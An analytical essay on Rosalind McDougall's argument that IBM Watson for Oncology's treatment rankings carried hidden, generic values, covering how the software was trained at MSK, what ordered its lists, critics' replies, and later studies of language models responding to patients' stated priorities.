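# Rosalind McDougall's use of IBM Watson for Oncology as a test case for values in medical AI

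## McDougall's question and why she chose Watson

Watson for Oncology was cancer software that IBM sold to hospitals in the 2010s. A doctor or nurse entered a patient's clinical details, and the software returned a list of treatments grouped as "recommended", "for consideration" or "not recommended". Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering (MSK), a cancer hospital in New York, trained it. It is the main example in Rosalind McDougall's *Computer knows best? The need for value-flexibility in medical AI* (2018), a short paper about what happens to a patient's own priorities when a computer has already ranked the treatments. McDougall argued that such a ranking carries a value judgement, that in Watson's case the value was a long life, and that the patient did not choose it. She also thought that software could help patients if their own values drove its recommendations, and she called such software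 value-flexible AI. Her paper does not settle whether Watson really ranked treatments by length of life, and it is harder still to determine whether her argument depends on that.

McDougall is a bioethicist, and her University of Melbourne page lists her as Professor in Health Ethics. She studied philosophy, genetics and bioethics at Melbourne and Oxford. She has taken part in ethics consultations on cases in Australian hospitals since 2008, according to Federation Press, which publishes a book she co-wrote on disagreements between doctors and parents.

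### From "doctor knows best" to shared decisions

The phrase "computer knows best" in the paper's title plays on "doctor knows best", an assumption that guided medicine for many decades. Doctors decided what was good for their patients without giving the patients' own values their due, which ethicists call paternalism. Much of the early work in bioethics attacked paternalism, and McDougall treats the attack as largely successful, at least in official doctrine. Her example is the Declaration of Geneva, the World Medical Association's modern version of the Hippocratic oath, which since 2017 has included a pledge to respect the patient's autonomy. She worries that assuming the computer knows best could bring paternalism back in a different form.

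Shared decision making replaced paternalism as the ideal. Doctor and patient choose a treatment together, guided by the medical evidence and the patient's own values. This is a middle position between the doctor deciding alone and the patient deciding alone, which would reduce the doctor to a technician carrying out orders. McDougall says it works most easily when the options have similar risks and benefits, and gets much harder when there is little evidence or when a patient refuses something the doctor thinks clearly necessary.

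She takes two ideas from this literature, and the rest of the paper depends on them. The first is that medical decisions involve values and preferences as well as clinical facts. A patient can learn from the evidence how likely a course of chemotherapy is to hold back the cancer, and how likely it is to cause vomiting or anaemia, but how much vomiting to accept for a few more months of life depends on what the patient values. It follows that the best treatment for one patient may not be the best for another in the same clinical state, which is the second idea. McDougall borrows an illustration from Liu and colleagues, in which one patient with a terminal disease chooses palliation (care aimed at comfort) and another chooses more chemotherapy, and neither is mistaken. If that is right, no single ranking of treatments can be correct for everyone with a given diagnosis, however good the evidence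 behind it.

Writers on shared decision making disagree about what doctor and patient share. Some, including Frankel, describe an exchange of information in which the doctor brings medical knowledge and the patient brings values and circumstances. Brock wants doctor and patient to explore and critically examine those values together. Gillick would start from the patient's goals rather than from a choice between treatments. McDougall relies on their shared view that the patient's values play some part in determining the best treatment, and she does not choose between their accounts.

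The disagreement probably matters more for software than she acknowledges. A list of treatments with the evidence attached might work quite well if sharing a decision is mostly an exchange of information. But if doctor and patient first have to work out what the patient wants from treatment, seeing the list before they talk could get in the way.

McDougall grants that ordinary practice falls well short of the ideal. She cites Couët and colleagues, who concluded that few health care providers consistently try to involve patients, and that even fewer adjust care to what patients prefer. She still holds the software to the ideal, arguing that people who build a new technology should aim for that rather than for current practice. That seems fair to ask of designers, but it leaves open whether a patient in 2018 was worse off with Watson than without it.

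### Why Watson

By 2018 developers were building AI for diagnosis and for choosing treatments. McDougall mentions a program for classifying skin cancers that performed as well as the 21 expert dermatologists its developers compared it with. She doesn't explain why she takes diagnosis no further, but her two ideas suggest a reason. Whether a skin growth is malignant doesn't depend on what the patient hopes for, whereas ranking treatments is a part of medicine where, on her account, the patient's values belong.

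IBM, Microsoft and Google were all developing software that recommended treatments. McDougall says she chose IBM's because it was a useful concrete example and the most widely discussed system of its kind. The second claim is plausible. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* (2017), a reprint of an investigation by the medical news site STAT, opens by describing how far the product fell short of IBM's promise to transform cancer treatment. Watson was already a household name because an earlier system under that brand had won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and IBM had since advertised it with Serena Williams and Bob Dylan. STAT's reporters called Watson the most visible attempt to use AI to find the best ways to prevent and treat disease. They wrote that the oncology product was further along in the clinic than IBM's other Watson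 products for health care.

Watson's fame was a reasonable ground for choosing it as an example but a weak one for generalising from it, and McDougall does not show that it was typical of treatment software. She may not need to for her purpose, since one real product is enough to show that a risk exists. But much of Watson's fame came from IBM's own publicity, which was also the source of much of her information about the product.

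IBM made its agreement with MSK in 2012 and began selling Watson for Oncology about two years later. Scientific American reported that by September 2017, MSK doctors and IBM engineers had trained the software in seven types of cancer, and just over 50 hospitals on five continents had agreements to use it. The number of hospitals that used it is less clear than the usual figures suggest. Two of the hospitals that had adopted it were American, and India and Southeast Asia brought in more business. Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought.

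Less than a year later, IBM was giving much larger numbers. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) repeated the company's figures of 13 cancers and 230 hospitals, and took the 230 to be users of Watson for Oncology. Morris (2018), in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*, quoted more of IBM's statement, which counted 230 hospitals using its "oncology and genomics offerings" together and said these had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients. Because the genomics product was a separate package, the number of hospitals with Watson for Oncology was at most 230 and probably lower.

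The software had also reached McDougall's own country, which gave her example some local interest. In June 2017 the Brisbane company Icon Group announced that its cancer centres across Australia would get access to it, as Startup Daily's *Medical company Icon Group launches AI assistant to help oncologists* (2017) reported. But the example fits a little awkwardly with her starting point, because much of Watson's business was in Asia, and she says that patient involvement has been widely adopted by Western health services but is not valued everywhere. The paper does not discuss the possibility that a hospital in Bangkok or Seoul might not accept the standard by which she judges the product, or might accept it in a different form.

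McDougall also wrote because hardly anyone in her field had written on the subject. Her research assistant, Cade Shadbolt, searched Google Scholar on 1 July 2018 for "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" in the top 15 bioethics journals and found eight articles from the previous decade on the ethics of using AI in patients' medical care. Watson for Oncology had been on sale for about four years by then.

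The count is low partly because it leaves out work that McDougall lists in the same passage: the 2014 book *Machine Medical Ethics*, discussions in clinical journals, articles in technology journals on devices such as surgical robots, and reports from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics and the Wellcome Trust. It also covers only ten years, and the question is older than that. At the end of the paper, she quotes de Dombal, who wrote in the same journal in 1987 that a computer used for decision support must not override the patient's autonomy. Still, eight articles across fifteen journals in ten years is very few, and it supports her fairly modest claim that bioethicists had not yet debated AI in medical treatment in any depth.

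### Her evidence about the product

McDougall names two sources in her text for how Watson worked, IBM's marketing video and an Australian documentary in which IBM's research manager describes the software as able to "learn and reason". In both cases the information comes from IBM, which was selling the product. She reports no trial of the software and no interviews with the doctors who used or trained it.

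Material like this is decent evidence of what a doctor would have seen on the screen. McDougall can use it to describe the three groups (green, amber and red), the links to published studies beside each treatment, and the information on side effects. She can also report that the software took details from the patient's record and prompted the doctor to check them, and that a hospital could adapt it to local guidelines and available drugs. Her figures for the literature behind it, over 300 journals and over 200 textbooks, come from IBM.

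The marketing is also direct evidence of how IBM wanted doctors to think about the product. McDougall quotes IBM's promise of more personal care and of choices made together with the patient, then asks whether a conversation that starts from a finished list of treatment options can deliver either. Whether the marketing was accurate hardly matters for this part of her case, because she is examining the promise itself.

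The demonstration is much weaker evidence of why a given treatment was in the green group. McDougall writes, without citing a source, that Watson ranked the options on outcome statistics, presented as "disease-free survival", the time a patient lives after treatment without the cancer returning. The screen may well have shown such a figure next to each treatment, but the MSK doctors could have sorted the treatments on other grounds, with the statistics added afterwards as information for the user. A viewer of a demonstration couldn't tell which had happened. Yet the paper offers little other support for her claim that Watson ranked treatments by length of life.

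Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela (2020) later used her description as a source. In *Ethics of medical AI*, a chapter for a Danish collection of cases in medical ethics, they explained how Watson worked by quoting her at length, including the sentence on disease-free survival. A footnote referred readers to an IBM marketing video and press coverage, including STAT's July 2018 report.

### The paper and the press reports

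Better information about Watson for Oncology was available while McDougall was writing. STAT published its first critical investigation at the start of September 2017, and Scientific American carried it on 6 September, almost ten months before the literature search of 1 July 2018. STAT's second report, based on internal IBM documents about unsafe recommendations, came out on 25 July 2018, and KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients* (2018) summarised it the same day.

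McDougall presented her work in October 2018 at the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities meeting in Anaheim. In her acknowledgements she thanks the audience there for feedback that improved the paper, so she was still working on the text in October, when both of STAT's reports were public. *Computer knows best?* discusses neither report. It was online by 23 November 2018, when a site that lists new research posted the abstract, and the *Journal of Medical Ethics* printed it in March 2019.

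McDougall's omission of the July report is easier to excuse than her omission of the 2017 investigation. The July report was mainly about bad advice, and a list of treatments can be medically sound and still reflect the wrong person's values. The 2017 investigation was more relevant to her argument. STAT's reporters had sat in on a training session in Manhattan where three MSK oncologists and five IBM engineers worked out which bladder cancer treatments the software should recommend, so they had watched people sort the treatments, a step her own sources left out.

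## How Watson for Oncology ranked treatments

### One case, from form to list

Doctors who used Watson saw a form and, a few seconds after completing it, a list of treatments. They did not see the sorting that STAT's reporters had watched in Manhattan. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, a nurse, Jean Thompson, spent about 90 minutes a week typing in patients' details and clicking a button marked "Ask Watson". Scientific American reported that for one patient, a 73-year-old with lung cancer, Watson recommended a course of chemotherapy the hospital's oncologists had already picked. One of them, Sujal Shah, said that the journal articles supplied with the recommendation gave him more confidence in it, though he had learned nothing new.

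The software could also take a patient's details straight from the medical record, as McDougall describes, but connecting it to a hospital's records was expensive. OncologyLive's *IBM Seeks Niche for Watson for Oncology* reported in 2019 that many oncologists typed the details in instead. At Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok, trained nurses typed them in and an oncologist checked the entries, according to Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021) in *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*.

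Typing patient data into Watson required judgement, because someone had to read the record, find the facts that matched the form and decide how to code them. In an Indian study of 638 breast cancer patients, two senior oncology fellows did this work. Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, suggested that the fellows might have done the hard part, leaving the software an easier classification task.

Keikes, Medlock and colleagues (2018) found in *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool* that the form needed at least 13 pieces of information for a patient who had already had surgery for colon cancer. Kim, Woo and colleagues (2019) list what a Korean hospital entered in *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer*, including age, stage, previous chemotherapy, gene mutations and the number of lymph nodes examined. Nothing on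 their list records what the patient hoped to get from treatment.

If a patient fell outside what Watson for Oncology covered, the software returned "out of scope" and no recommendation. *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology and clinical practice* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports that this happened with 15 of 165 patients with advanced lung cancer at a Beijing hospital. For the other patients, the software used its training cases, which Suwanvecho and colleagues call its source of "ground truth", to sort the possible treatments into green, amber and red.

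A doctor could then open any treatment on the list. McDougall describes two tabs of literature, one with studies that MSK doctors had chosen to support the treatment and the other with studies that the software had found for that kind of patient. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*, a Chinese study of 250 cases, reports that for drug treatments the software also gave doses, side effects and ways to treat them.

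Adapting the software to local practice had limits. Nan Chen, who ran the Watson programme at Bumrungrad, said doctors there had little interest in getting back the guidance they had just taught the software. In Beijing, Yao and colleagues used a 2019 version that still left out icotinib and nedaplatin, two lung cancer drugs approved in China but not in the United States.

### How MSK trained it

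MSK doctors, working with IBM engineers, decided what patient information Watson required and what it should recommend. For breast cancer, the software eventually held 270 attributes, including other illnesses, genetic profile, earlier treatment and how well the patient's major organs worked. Experts had confirmed that evidence supported using each one in treatment decisions.

The doctors then worked through cases with the software, a routine that Andrew Seidman, one of MSK's lead trainers, described at a breast cancer symposium. Chief Healthcare Executive reported his talk in *Watson for Oncology is Learning Daily, but Still Lacking Validation*. A doctor spent five to seven minutes on each case, entering the information the computer needed. The doctors and the software each graded the possible treatments green, yellow or red, then compared grades. The trainers dreaded finding a treatment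 that one side had graded green and the other red, but disagreements between yellow and green were far more common. McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues (2019) report in *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, a study with IBM employees among its authors, that the trainers did this with over 550 breast cancer test cases and fed the corrections back into the software.

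Seidman said that the doctors training Watson sometimes realised it had been right and they had been wrong. This is some evidence that the software did more than reproduce its training, but the doctors still relied on their own judgement to decide which answer was right.

Watson was trained on a small number of cases. STAT reported figures from an internal IBM presentation of July 2017, which covered eight cancers and ranged from 635 cases for lung cancer to 106 for ovarian cancer. One or two doctors had trained the software for each type of cancer, and nobody had consulted a statistician about how many cases it needed. By comparison, Keikes and colleagues had to invent 190 patients to test Watson on every branch of the Dutch guideline for a single decision, whether to give chemotherapy after surgery for colon cancer. Software that learns from examples doesn't need one for every branch, but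 with 106 cases for all of ovarian cancer, Watson still had to extrapolate a great deal.

By then the training cases were synthetic, with patients invented by MSK doctors and IBM engineers. MSK told STAT that the project had started with historical cases in 2014, while the product was still in development, and that IBM then judged synthetic ones more suitable. MSK's two reasons were that standards of care change so fast that old records may show treatments doctors no longer favour, and that an invented case can include a range of treatments, whereas a real record shows only what one patient received. The first reason is serious. Mark Kris, MSK's lead trainer, told STAT that guidelines for metastatic lung cancer had recently changed within a week, and that updating Watson meant adding new literature and new cases.

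Public statements about the cases did not match this account. In 2018 John Kelly, an IBM senior vice president, said Watson had taken in all of MSK's historic patients and results. STAT's 2017 investigation also reported that later bladder cancer sessions were expected to use real patients' data. The internal presentation and MSK's statement are better evidence, since they agree with each other and neither helped to sell the product.

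The switch to synthetic cases affects McDougall's claim about survival. Historical records can show how long patients lived after treatment, and software could in principle learn from that. Synthetic cases describe invented patients, so the doctors could attach the treatment they thought best but not an outcome. Any ranking learned from these cases was therefore based on the doctors' opinions.

### What the literature search did

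STAT's reporters found that Watson's training determined its recommendation, and that the software then searched the literature for studies to put beside it. McDougall's description gives the literature a larger role. She writes that the system produced its ranked options by conducting "a vast analysis of published evidence" and drawing on its training. IBM's figures for journals and textbooks also made it easy to think that Watson worked out the best treatment from published research.

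Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, found that Watson recommended a taxane, a kind of chemotherapy, for some patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. He normally used taxanes only when it had, and the supporting study showed that they worked in those patients. Kang could not find out why the software had recommended the drug. The mismatch would be a strange mistake if the recommendation had come from the study, but it makes more sense if the recommendation came first and the study was added afterward.

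Published research still influenced the ranking indirectly. The MSK doctors had read the trials, and Kim and colleagues say that the candidate treatments came partly from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an American body whose recommendations many oncologists follow. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a systematic review that covers 26 studies of Watson, describes it as a knowledge-based system with "limited" machine learning, whereas IBM spoke of software that could learn and reason.

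### The bladder cancer session

Where trial evidence was lacking, the doctors had to use their own judgement. At the session STAT attended, the three MSK oncologists, who specialised in surgery, radiation and drug treatment, had to decide what Watson should recommend when a bladder cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. One option was to remove the bladder. Tim Donahue, the surgeon, said that the operation seldom cures such patients and that, in his experience, it does not extend their lives. Another option was more chemotherapy, combined with radiation.

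Marisa Kollmeier, the radiation oncologist, called this "the hard part of this whole game". The doctors did not have a randomised trial for every decision, and she did not see how, without evidence, they could know that a treatment belonged in green. They chose anyway, then moved on to many other kinds of patient. They had plenty of evidence for some of those decisions, but STAT's reporters noted that uncertainty about what patients would prefer made others even harder.

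STAT did not report which colour the operation got, but Donahue's comment is still the best direct evidence for McDougall's view that length of life drove the ranking, because he judged the operation by whether it cured people or helped them live longer. It is only one remark about one treatment, based on his experience rather than a survival statistic. Still, a trainer who judges treatments this way will pass some of that judgment on to the software.

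Seidman, who led the session, called the training "a very unapologetic bias". He said that MSK's doctors followed the evidence where there was any, and that where there was none, their experience with a vast number of patients was the next best thing to a randomised trial. He also wanted to share that experience with doctors who rarely saw the less common cancers. His argument looks strongest at a hospital in Mongolia that had no cancer specialists. Its doctors followed Watson's suggestions almost every time, according to Chen, whose company owned most of the hospital.

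Relying on experienced doctors' opinions is a good answer to the worry about missing trials, since those opinions are usually better than inexperienced guesses. It answers McDougall less well, because experience teaches doctors what a treatment does to people but can't settle how much of that a particular patient should accept.

### What put the treatments in order

After her sentence on disease-free survival, McDougall claims that the value behind the ranking was "maximising lifespan". She treats the two as the same, but a treatment can lengthen disease-free survival without lengthening life.

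Disease-free survival is the time a patient lives without the cancer returning. Overall survival is the time a patient lives after diagnosis or the start of treatment, whether or not the cancer returns, so it measures lifespan more closely. Suppose that patients on treatment A typically stay cancer-free for five years and live for seven, while patients on a gentler treatment B stay cancer-free for four years and live for eight. Ranking by disease-free survival would put A first, even though B has the longer overall survival. A patient who dreads the cancer coming back might reasonably choose A, so ranking by disease-free survival can reflect a value other than living longer. Researchers often use disease-free survival as a stand-in for overall survival because the results arrive sooner. McDougall may have had that in mind, but she doesn't say so.

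Watson also can't have ranked every patient's treatments by disease-free survival. The measure is of no use for most patients with advanced disease, because treatment never clears their cancer and so it cannot return. Yet Watson ranked treatments for them too. Of the 165 patients in Beijing, 138 had stage IV cancer, the most advanced stage. At best, McDougall's description fits patients with earlier-stage cancers.

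STAT's account conflicts with hers more directly. Its 2017 investigation found that Watson's recommendations followed the treatment preferences of MSK's doctors, and that Watson was not trained to base them on whether patients had lived, died or survived longer than similar patients. McNamara and colleagues, writing from inside the project, support this by defining the green group as "the MSKCC preferred approach" (MSKCC is a longer abbreviation of MSK's name). They also call the options "confidence-ranked", but do not explain what the confidence refers to.

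The misunderstanding may have arisen because survival figures appeared on the screen. Uhn Lee, who ran the Watson programme at a South Korean hospital, told STAT that the display put the survival rate right beside a recommended treatment. McNamara and colleagues tested a version with an add-on from the data company Cota. The add-on used patients' records to show *overall* survival, meaning how many similar patients were alive after one and three years.

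Other descriptions say that the order reflected the strength of the evidence. The caption of an IBM illustration in The ASCO Post's *How Watson for Oncology Is Advancing Personalized Patient Care* says that Watson ranked treatments by the level of supporting evidence, as selected by MSK. Yao and colleagues describe green treatments as having a strong base of evidence and red ones as having specific contraindications or strong evidence against them. *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology*, a Korean study of stomach cancer, uses almost the same words, so the two descriptions are probably not independent.

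Strength of evidence cannot fully explain the ranking either, because the bladder cancer doctors had to assign colours even where they had little evidence. McDougall could also still be partly right if Watson ranked treatments by evidence. Evidence for a treatment is evidence that it achieves a particular result, and if MSK's doctors mostly looked for evidence of longer survival, length of life would have shaped the ranking without Watson sorting treatments by a survival statistic.

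Kim and colleagues come closest to describing the method. According to them, the software took account of the criteria for including or excluding a treatment, the drugs, the patient's other illnesses, contraindications and MSK's preferences. It then ranked the options with "Watson's scoring algorithms, which are confidential". Watson did not recommend the drug oxaliplatin for patients over 70, which they attributed to peripheral neuropathy, the nerve damage that the drug can cause. If they are right, the ranking gave weight to a harm that mainly affects quality of life rather than survival. But they were inferring the reason from the output, and the software might have ranked the drug lower because older patients benefit less from it.

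Other outputs are just as hard to interpret. In the American study by McNamara and colleagues, Watson recommended hormone treatment for an 85-year-old whose breast cancer had spread to five lymph nodes, while all three specialists chose chemotherapy. It recommended chemotherapy for a 77-year-old with a small, early breast cancer, while two of the specialists preferred hormone treatment. A system that only maximised lifespan would be unlikely to choose the gentler treatment for the more dangerous cancer, though the age difference might explain it. But in earlier testing, doctors at the same hospital had noticed that Watson tended to treat older women more aggressively than they did.

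The most detailed technical description is an online supplement to the Indian breast cancer study that Somashekhar and colleagues published in 2018. Coiera read it and reported that the software turned each patient into a list of coded features and passed the list to an unspecified kind of machine-learning engine. He could only presume that the engine matched patients' features to treatments. Keikes and colleagues called Watson a black box and doubted that outsiders could reconstruct its reasoning even with access to the whole system.

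The best-supported account is that Watson reproduced, with some errors, the grades that a few MSK doctors would have given, and that those doctors cared about survival, toxicity and the strength of the evidence. McDougall's statement about disease-free survival is therefore probably wrong about how treatments got their colours. It could still be right about the order *within* a colour, since the green group might hold several treatments and Watson could have listed those by a survival figure. None of these sources rules that out for early cancers. They also don't show how the scoring weighed a longer life against a more comfortable one, or whether the MSK doctors ever agreed on that.

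## The values McDougall saw in the ranking, and her critics' replies

McDougall argued that ranking treatments requires a standard of better and worse, which trial results alone don't supply. The standard she saw in Watson was a long life. She called it generic, because it was the same for every patient, and "essentially covert", because the software did not prompt doctors or patients to see a value judgement in the list.

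Patients' priorities differ, so Watson could rank the wrong treatment first for a particular patient. The patient might not notice, because the list looked like a factual answer. McDougall, citing Goodman, warned that people would think the computer had worked out the right treatment. She thought a system that named only one treatment would be even worse.

McDougall objects that the values behind the ranking are hidden and that the ranking does not adjust to each patient's own values. Disclosure would fix only the first problem. If IBM had printed "ranked by length of life" above every list, a patient who cared more about comfort would still have got the same list. The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* describes a recent paper, led by Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, that proposes labelling medical AI tools with the values and priorities built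 into them. Such a label might make a doctor more cautious, but it would not change the ranking either.

Neither of McDougall's complaints requires the standard to have been lifespan. This matters because MSK doctors' judgement probably did more than any survival statistic to sort the treatments. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* reaches a similar conclusion from a weaker premise. It argues that because chemotherapy regimens can trade longevity against comfort, putting them into Watson's three groups is a value-laden decision, whatever the method. Other writers have repeated the stronger claim. Zohny, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Which AI doctor would you like to see?*, cite an earlier paper by Savulescu and colleagues for the view that Watson ranked treatments by length of life rather than quality of life, a danger they call "machine paternalism".

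### A worked example

An invented example shows how much depends on the standard. Suppose treatment A keeps 60% of patients alive and free of cancer for five years and has a burden of 20, on a made-up scale covering side effects and time in hospital. Treatment B keeps 54% free of cancer and has a burden of 5. A patient could score each treatment like this:

score = disease-free survival − w × burden

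Here w measures how much the patient minds the burden, as the percentage points of survival he or she would give up to avoid one point of it. A scores 60 − 20w and B scores 54 − 5w, so A leads if w is below 0.4 and B leads if it is above. For a patient with w = 0.1, A scores 58 and B scores 53.5. For a patient with w = 1, A scores 40 and B scores 49. These patients can agree on all four survival and burden figures and still need different rankings.

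Ranking by disease-free survival alone in effect sets w at 0 for every patient. A panel of doctors who take side effects seriously might in effect set it at 0.3. Both methods put A first, and both are wrong for a patient whose w is 1. So McDougall could be mistaken about which value determined the order of Watson's lists and still be right that a fixed value misleads some patients.

McDougall's complaint is limited because values change the order only where one treatment is better in one respect and worse in another. If the example included a treatment C with 50% survival and a burden of 25, C would come last for every patient who prefers less burden. McDougall doesn't estimate how many of Watson's lists involved a trade-off. Such trade-offs are common in cancer treatment, but if most of Watson's red treatments were like C, the software was misranking fewer options than her argument implies.

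### Whether the patient's values can wait

McDougall anticipates the objection that Watson only produced a list, and that the doctor could then discuss the evidence, side effects and timeframes with the patient, whose values would enter at that point. She replies that this isn't shared decision making. In her view, respect for autonomy requires the patient's values to drive the ranking, and a patient who can only react to a finished list has a smaller part in the decision.

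McDougall argues for this step least. The patient with a w of 1 can look at A at the top of the list, read about its side effects and choose B. It isn't obvious what she has lost. The order may pull her and her doctor towards A, so that some patients end up with a treatment that suits them less well. Researchers can test that claim about behaviour. Or the process may wrong her even if she ends up with B, because it treats her values as an afterthought. McDougall's wording is closer to the second possibility, but I suspect most readers would find the first more worrying.

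### Value-flexible AI

McDougall's remedy is software in which the patient supplies w, the weighting of values used to rank treatments. She develops it from value-sensitive design, a method associated with Batya Friedman. Designers using this method carry out three kinds of investigation. They ask conceptual questions, such as who the technology affects and how to trade one value against another, study the setting where people will use it, and work out which technical features would support the values they have identified.

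McDougall objects that writers in this tradition mostly look for values that people share. Dignum discusses how to identify the values of a society or community. Van Wynsberghe would build care robots around attentiveness, responsibility, competence and reciprocity, which are general values of care that don't vary with the person receiving it. A hospital could follow either approach and still give every patient with the same clinical details the same list of treatments.

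McDougall takes a precedent from urban planning. Borning and colleagues were designing a simulation for people who disagreed bitterly about how a city should develop. They separated the values the simulation would support from those that mattered only to some stakeholders. They decided that it should not favour any stakeholder's values in advance, but should let people state what mattered to them and judge the alternatives accordingly. Clinical software might similarly support the patient's autonomy while leaving open how much a longer life counts against comfort.

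The precedent shows that designers can let users decide a value. Residents of a city have to live with one plan, so letting each of them rank the options doesn't settle the dispute. Medicine is easier in that respect, because a patient's treatment is mostly the patient's own concern. But a patient recently diagnosed with cancer may not know what she wants, while people who contest a development usually do.

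McDougall leaves the design open. She asks how such a system would work in the clinic, whether it could overcome the known barriers to shared decisions, whether it could adjust as a patient's priorities change during an illness, and whether it could help when doctor and patient disagree. She also suggests that if the software required the patient's goals before it could rank treatments, doctors would have a reason to ask about them, which many don't do now.

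### Di Nucci's first two objections

The same journal soon published a reply by Ezio Di Nucci of the University of Copenhagen, *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* (2019). He treated McDougall's paper as an example of "techno-apocalyptic" writing and found three problems with it. McDougall answered in June of that year with *No we shouldn’t be afraid of medical AI* (2019). She denied that her argument was techno-apocalyptic and repeated that systems like Watson create both risks and opportunities for shared decision making. This describes the original paper fairly, since much of it is about how to build better systems.

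Di Nucci first objects that McDougall confuses AI with machine learning. He thinks AI aims to imitate the creative things humans do, while machine learning does calculations beyond human capacity, and that calling Watson AI makes it sound more frightening than it is. He insists that this is more than a quarrel over words. But McDougall's argument doesn't depend on whether Watson is called AI. A printed chart that sorted treatments with a fixed w would raise the same problem, as would a doctor who refused to change w.

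His second objection is better. He agrees that Watson must take patients' values into account, but argues that machine learning is particularly well placed to do this, certainly better placed than overworked oncologists. He adds that a general argument about medical AI shouldn't rest on one version of one company's product. McDougall can accept nearly all of this, because she asks for exactly this kind of software, which can respond to individual values. But Watson's form had no place to enter what the patient wanted, so the remaining question between them is whether the capability will be used if nobody demands it.

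Di Nucci also conflates two kinds of personalisation. Large sets of patient data can improve the estimate of how well treatment A would work for a woman of 70 with a particular mutation, which changes the 60 and the 20 in the example, but they don't reveal her w. Software could estimate it from what similar women chose, but then her ranking would depend on other people's values, so somebody has to ask her to find out her own.

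Language models can at least produce that kind of conversation. Zohny and colleagues had GPT-4 write dialogues between a doctor and a 43-year-old woman with breast cancer, in four styles of medical communication. In the paternalistic dialogue, the doctor presses for a mastectomy. In another, the doctor asks what matters most to her, learns that she wants to keep working and be there for her children, and helps her settle on a plan that avoids chemotherapy if possible. GPT-4 wrote the patient's lines as well as the doctor's, so the dialogues show what the software can produce but aren't evidence that real patients would benefit.

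### Experiments with patients' stated values

Two studies from 2026 bear more directly on Di Nucci's second objection. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four language models two patient cases, one in oncology and one in cardiology, and added a different statement from the patient each time. For example, one statement put quality of life above length of life, and another asked for the longest possible life whatever the side effects. The models rated how aggressive their own recommendations were on a scale from 1 to 5.

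All four models changed their advice, on average by 13% to 27% of the largest possible shift. Statements about quality and length of life, the trade-off McDougall had in mind, had some of the biggest effects. Basu had predicted the direction of the change for eight of the statements. DeepSeek-R1 shifted in that direction on all eight, and Gemini 3 Pro on five. The models also differed when given no stated preferences, with GPT-5.2 averaging 3.5 for aggressiveness and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaging 2.

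This supports Di Nucci's claim that software can respond to what a patient says. It is harder to tell whether the response was large enough, because nobody had worked out how far the advice should have moved. Basu treats the modest shifts as a shortcoming, but raising a patient's w from 0.1 to 0.3 shouldn't change the order of A and B at all. The study is a pilot, with two cases, one run per condition and the models grading themselves.

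Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, used 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable recommendations. When they reversed the value-laden sentences in each case, three leading models changed their decision 23% of the time. Rewording those sentences without changing their meaning changed fewer than 9% of decisions, and asking again changed 3%. The reversed sentences probably covered more than the patient's wishes, so 23% is only a rough guide to how much those wishes affected the models' decisions.

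Their other results look more like what McDougall worried about. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of a panel of 25 American doctors chose the same option, yet a typical model gave the same answer at least 90% of the time in about four-fifths of the cases. Four of the twelve models gave much less weight to autonomy than the panel did, although the exact weights are uncertain because they depend on how doctors labelled the values at stake in each case. A patient who sees several doctors may hear several views, but a hospital that installs one model would give all its patients the same view. Chandak and colleagues consider it an open question whether anyone can reliably steer a model to a particular patient's values.

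On this evidence, Di Nucci was right that software could take account of values, but too quick to assume that it would do this well. These results apply to particular versions of the models, and later versions may do better.

### Advice that doctors follow

Di Nucci's third objection is that Watson gave advice but did not make decisions. He argues that the clinician decides together with the patient, and that respect for autonomy requires involving the patient in the decision but not in the advice. He adds that human doctors already present ranked options, so if ranking is a problem, it isn't a new one.

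But Di Nucci uses "evidence" and "evidence-based advice" interchangeably. The statement that A keeps 60% of patients free of cancer is evidence, and one can make it without knowing w. Putting A in the green group is a recommendation, which requires a value for w even if the doctor can ignore it. His point about human doctors is fair, though McDougall has already conceded that they often fall short, and a patient can at least ask a doctor why he prefers A.

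The practical importance of the distinction depends on how often doctors follow Watson's advice. McNamara and colleagues tested this at a cancer centre in Hackensack, New Jersey, using the records of 88 postmenopausal women with breast cancer. Three breast cancer specialists and ten oncologists who mainly treated other cancers chose treatments for a selection of the cases, then saw Watson's options and chose again.

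| | Green or amber, before Watson | Green or amber, after Watson | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 89.7% | 88.5% | 6.4% |
| Non-specialists | 75.5% | 95.3% | about 39% |

The specialists' choices barely changed, but the non-specialists' changed a lot. The non-specialists chose fewer red treatments and also fewer amber ones, which fell from 13.0% to 7.4% of their choices, while green ones rose from 62.5% to 87.9%. Amber was for evidence-based alternatives, where one might expect to find a treatment like B.

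This doesn't show that the advice did harm. Doctors working outside their specialty may simply have learned what a specialist would do, which was the product's purpose. The study also has weaknesses. Employees of IBM and Cota co-wrote it, and it had no comparison group of doctors who reconsidered without Watson. The doctors also saw Cota's data on similar patients, so the changes in their decisions can't all be attributed to Watson's ranking. And because they worked from written cases, no patient could object to their choices.

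Still, saying that Watson only gives advice is a weak defence if non-specialists change nearly four in ten decisions after seeing that advice. They had the most to gain from Watson's medical knowledge and were also the most likely to adopt whatever values came with it. McNamara and colleagues mention focus groups run by MSK investigators, in which patients liked the idea of computer support but worried that doctors would rely on it too much.

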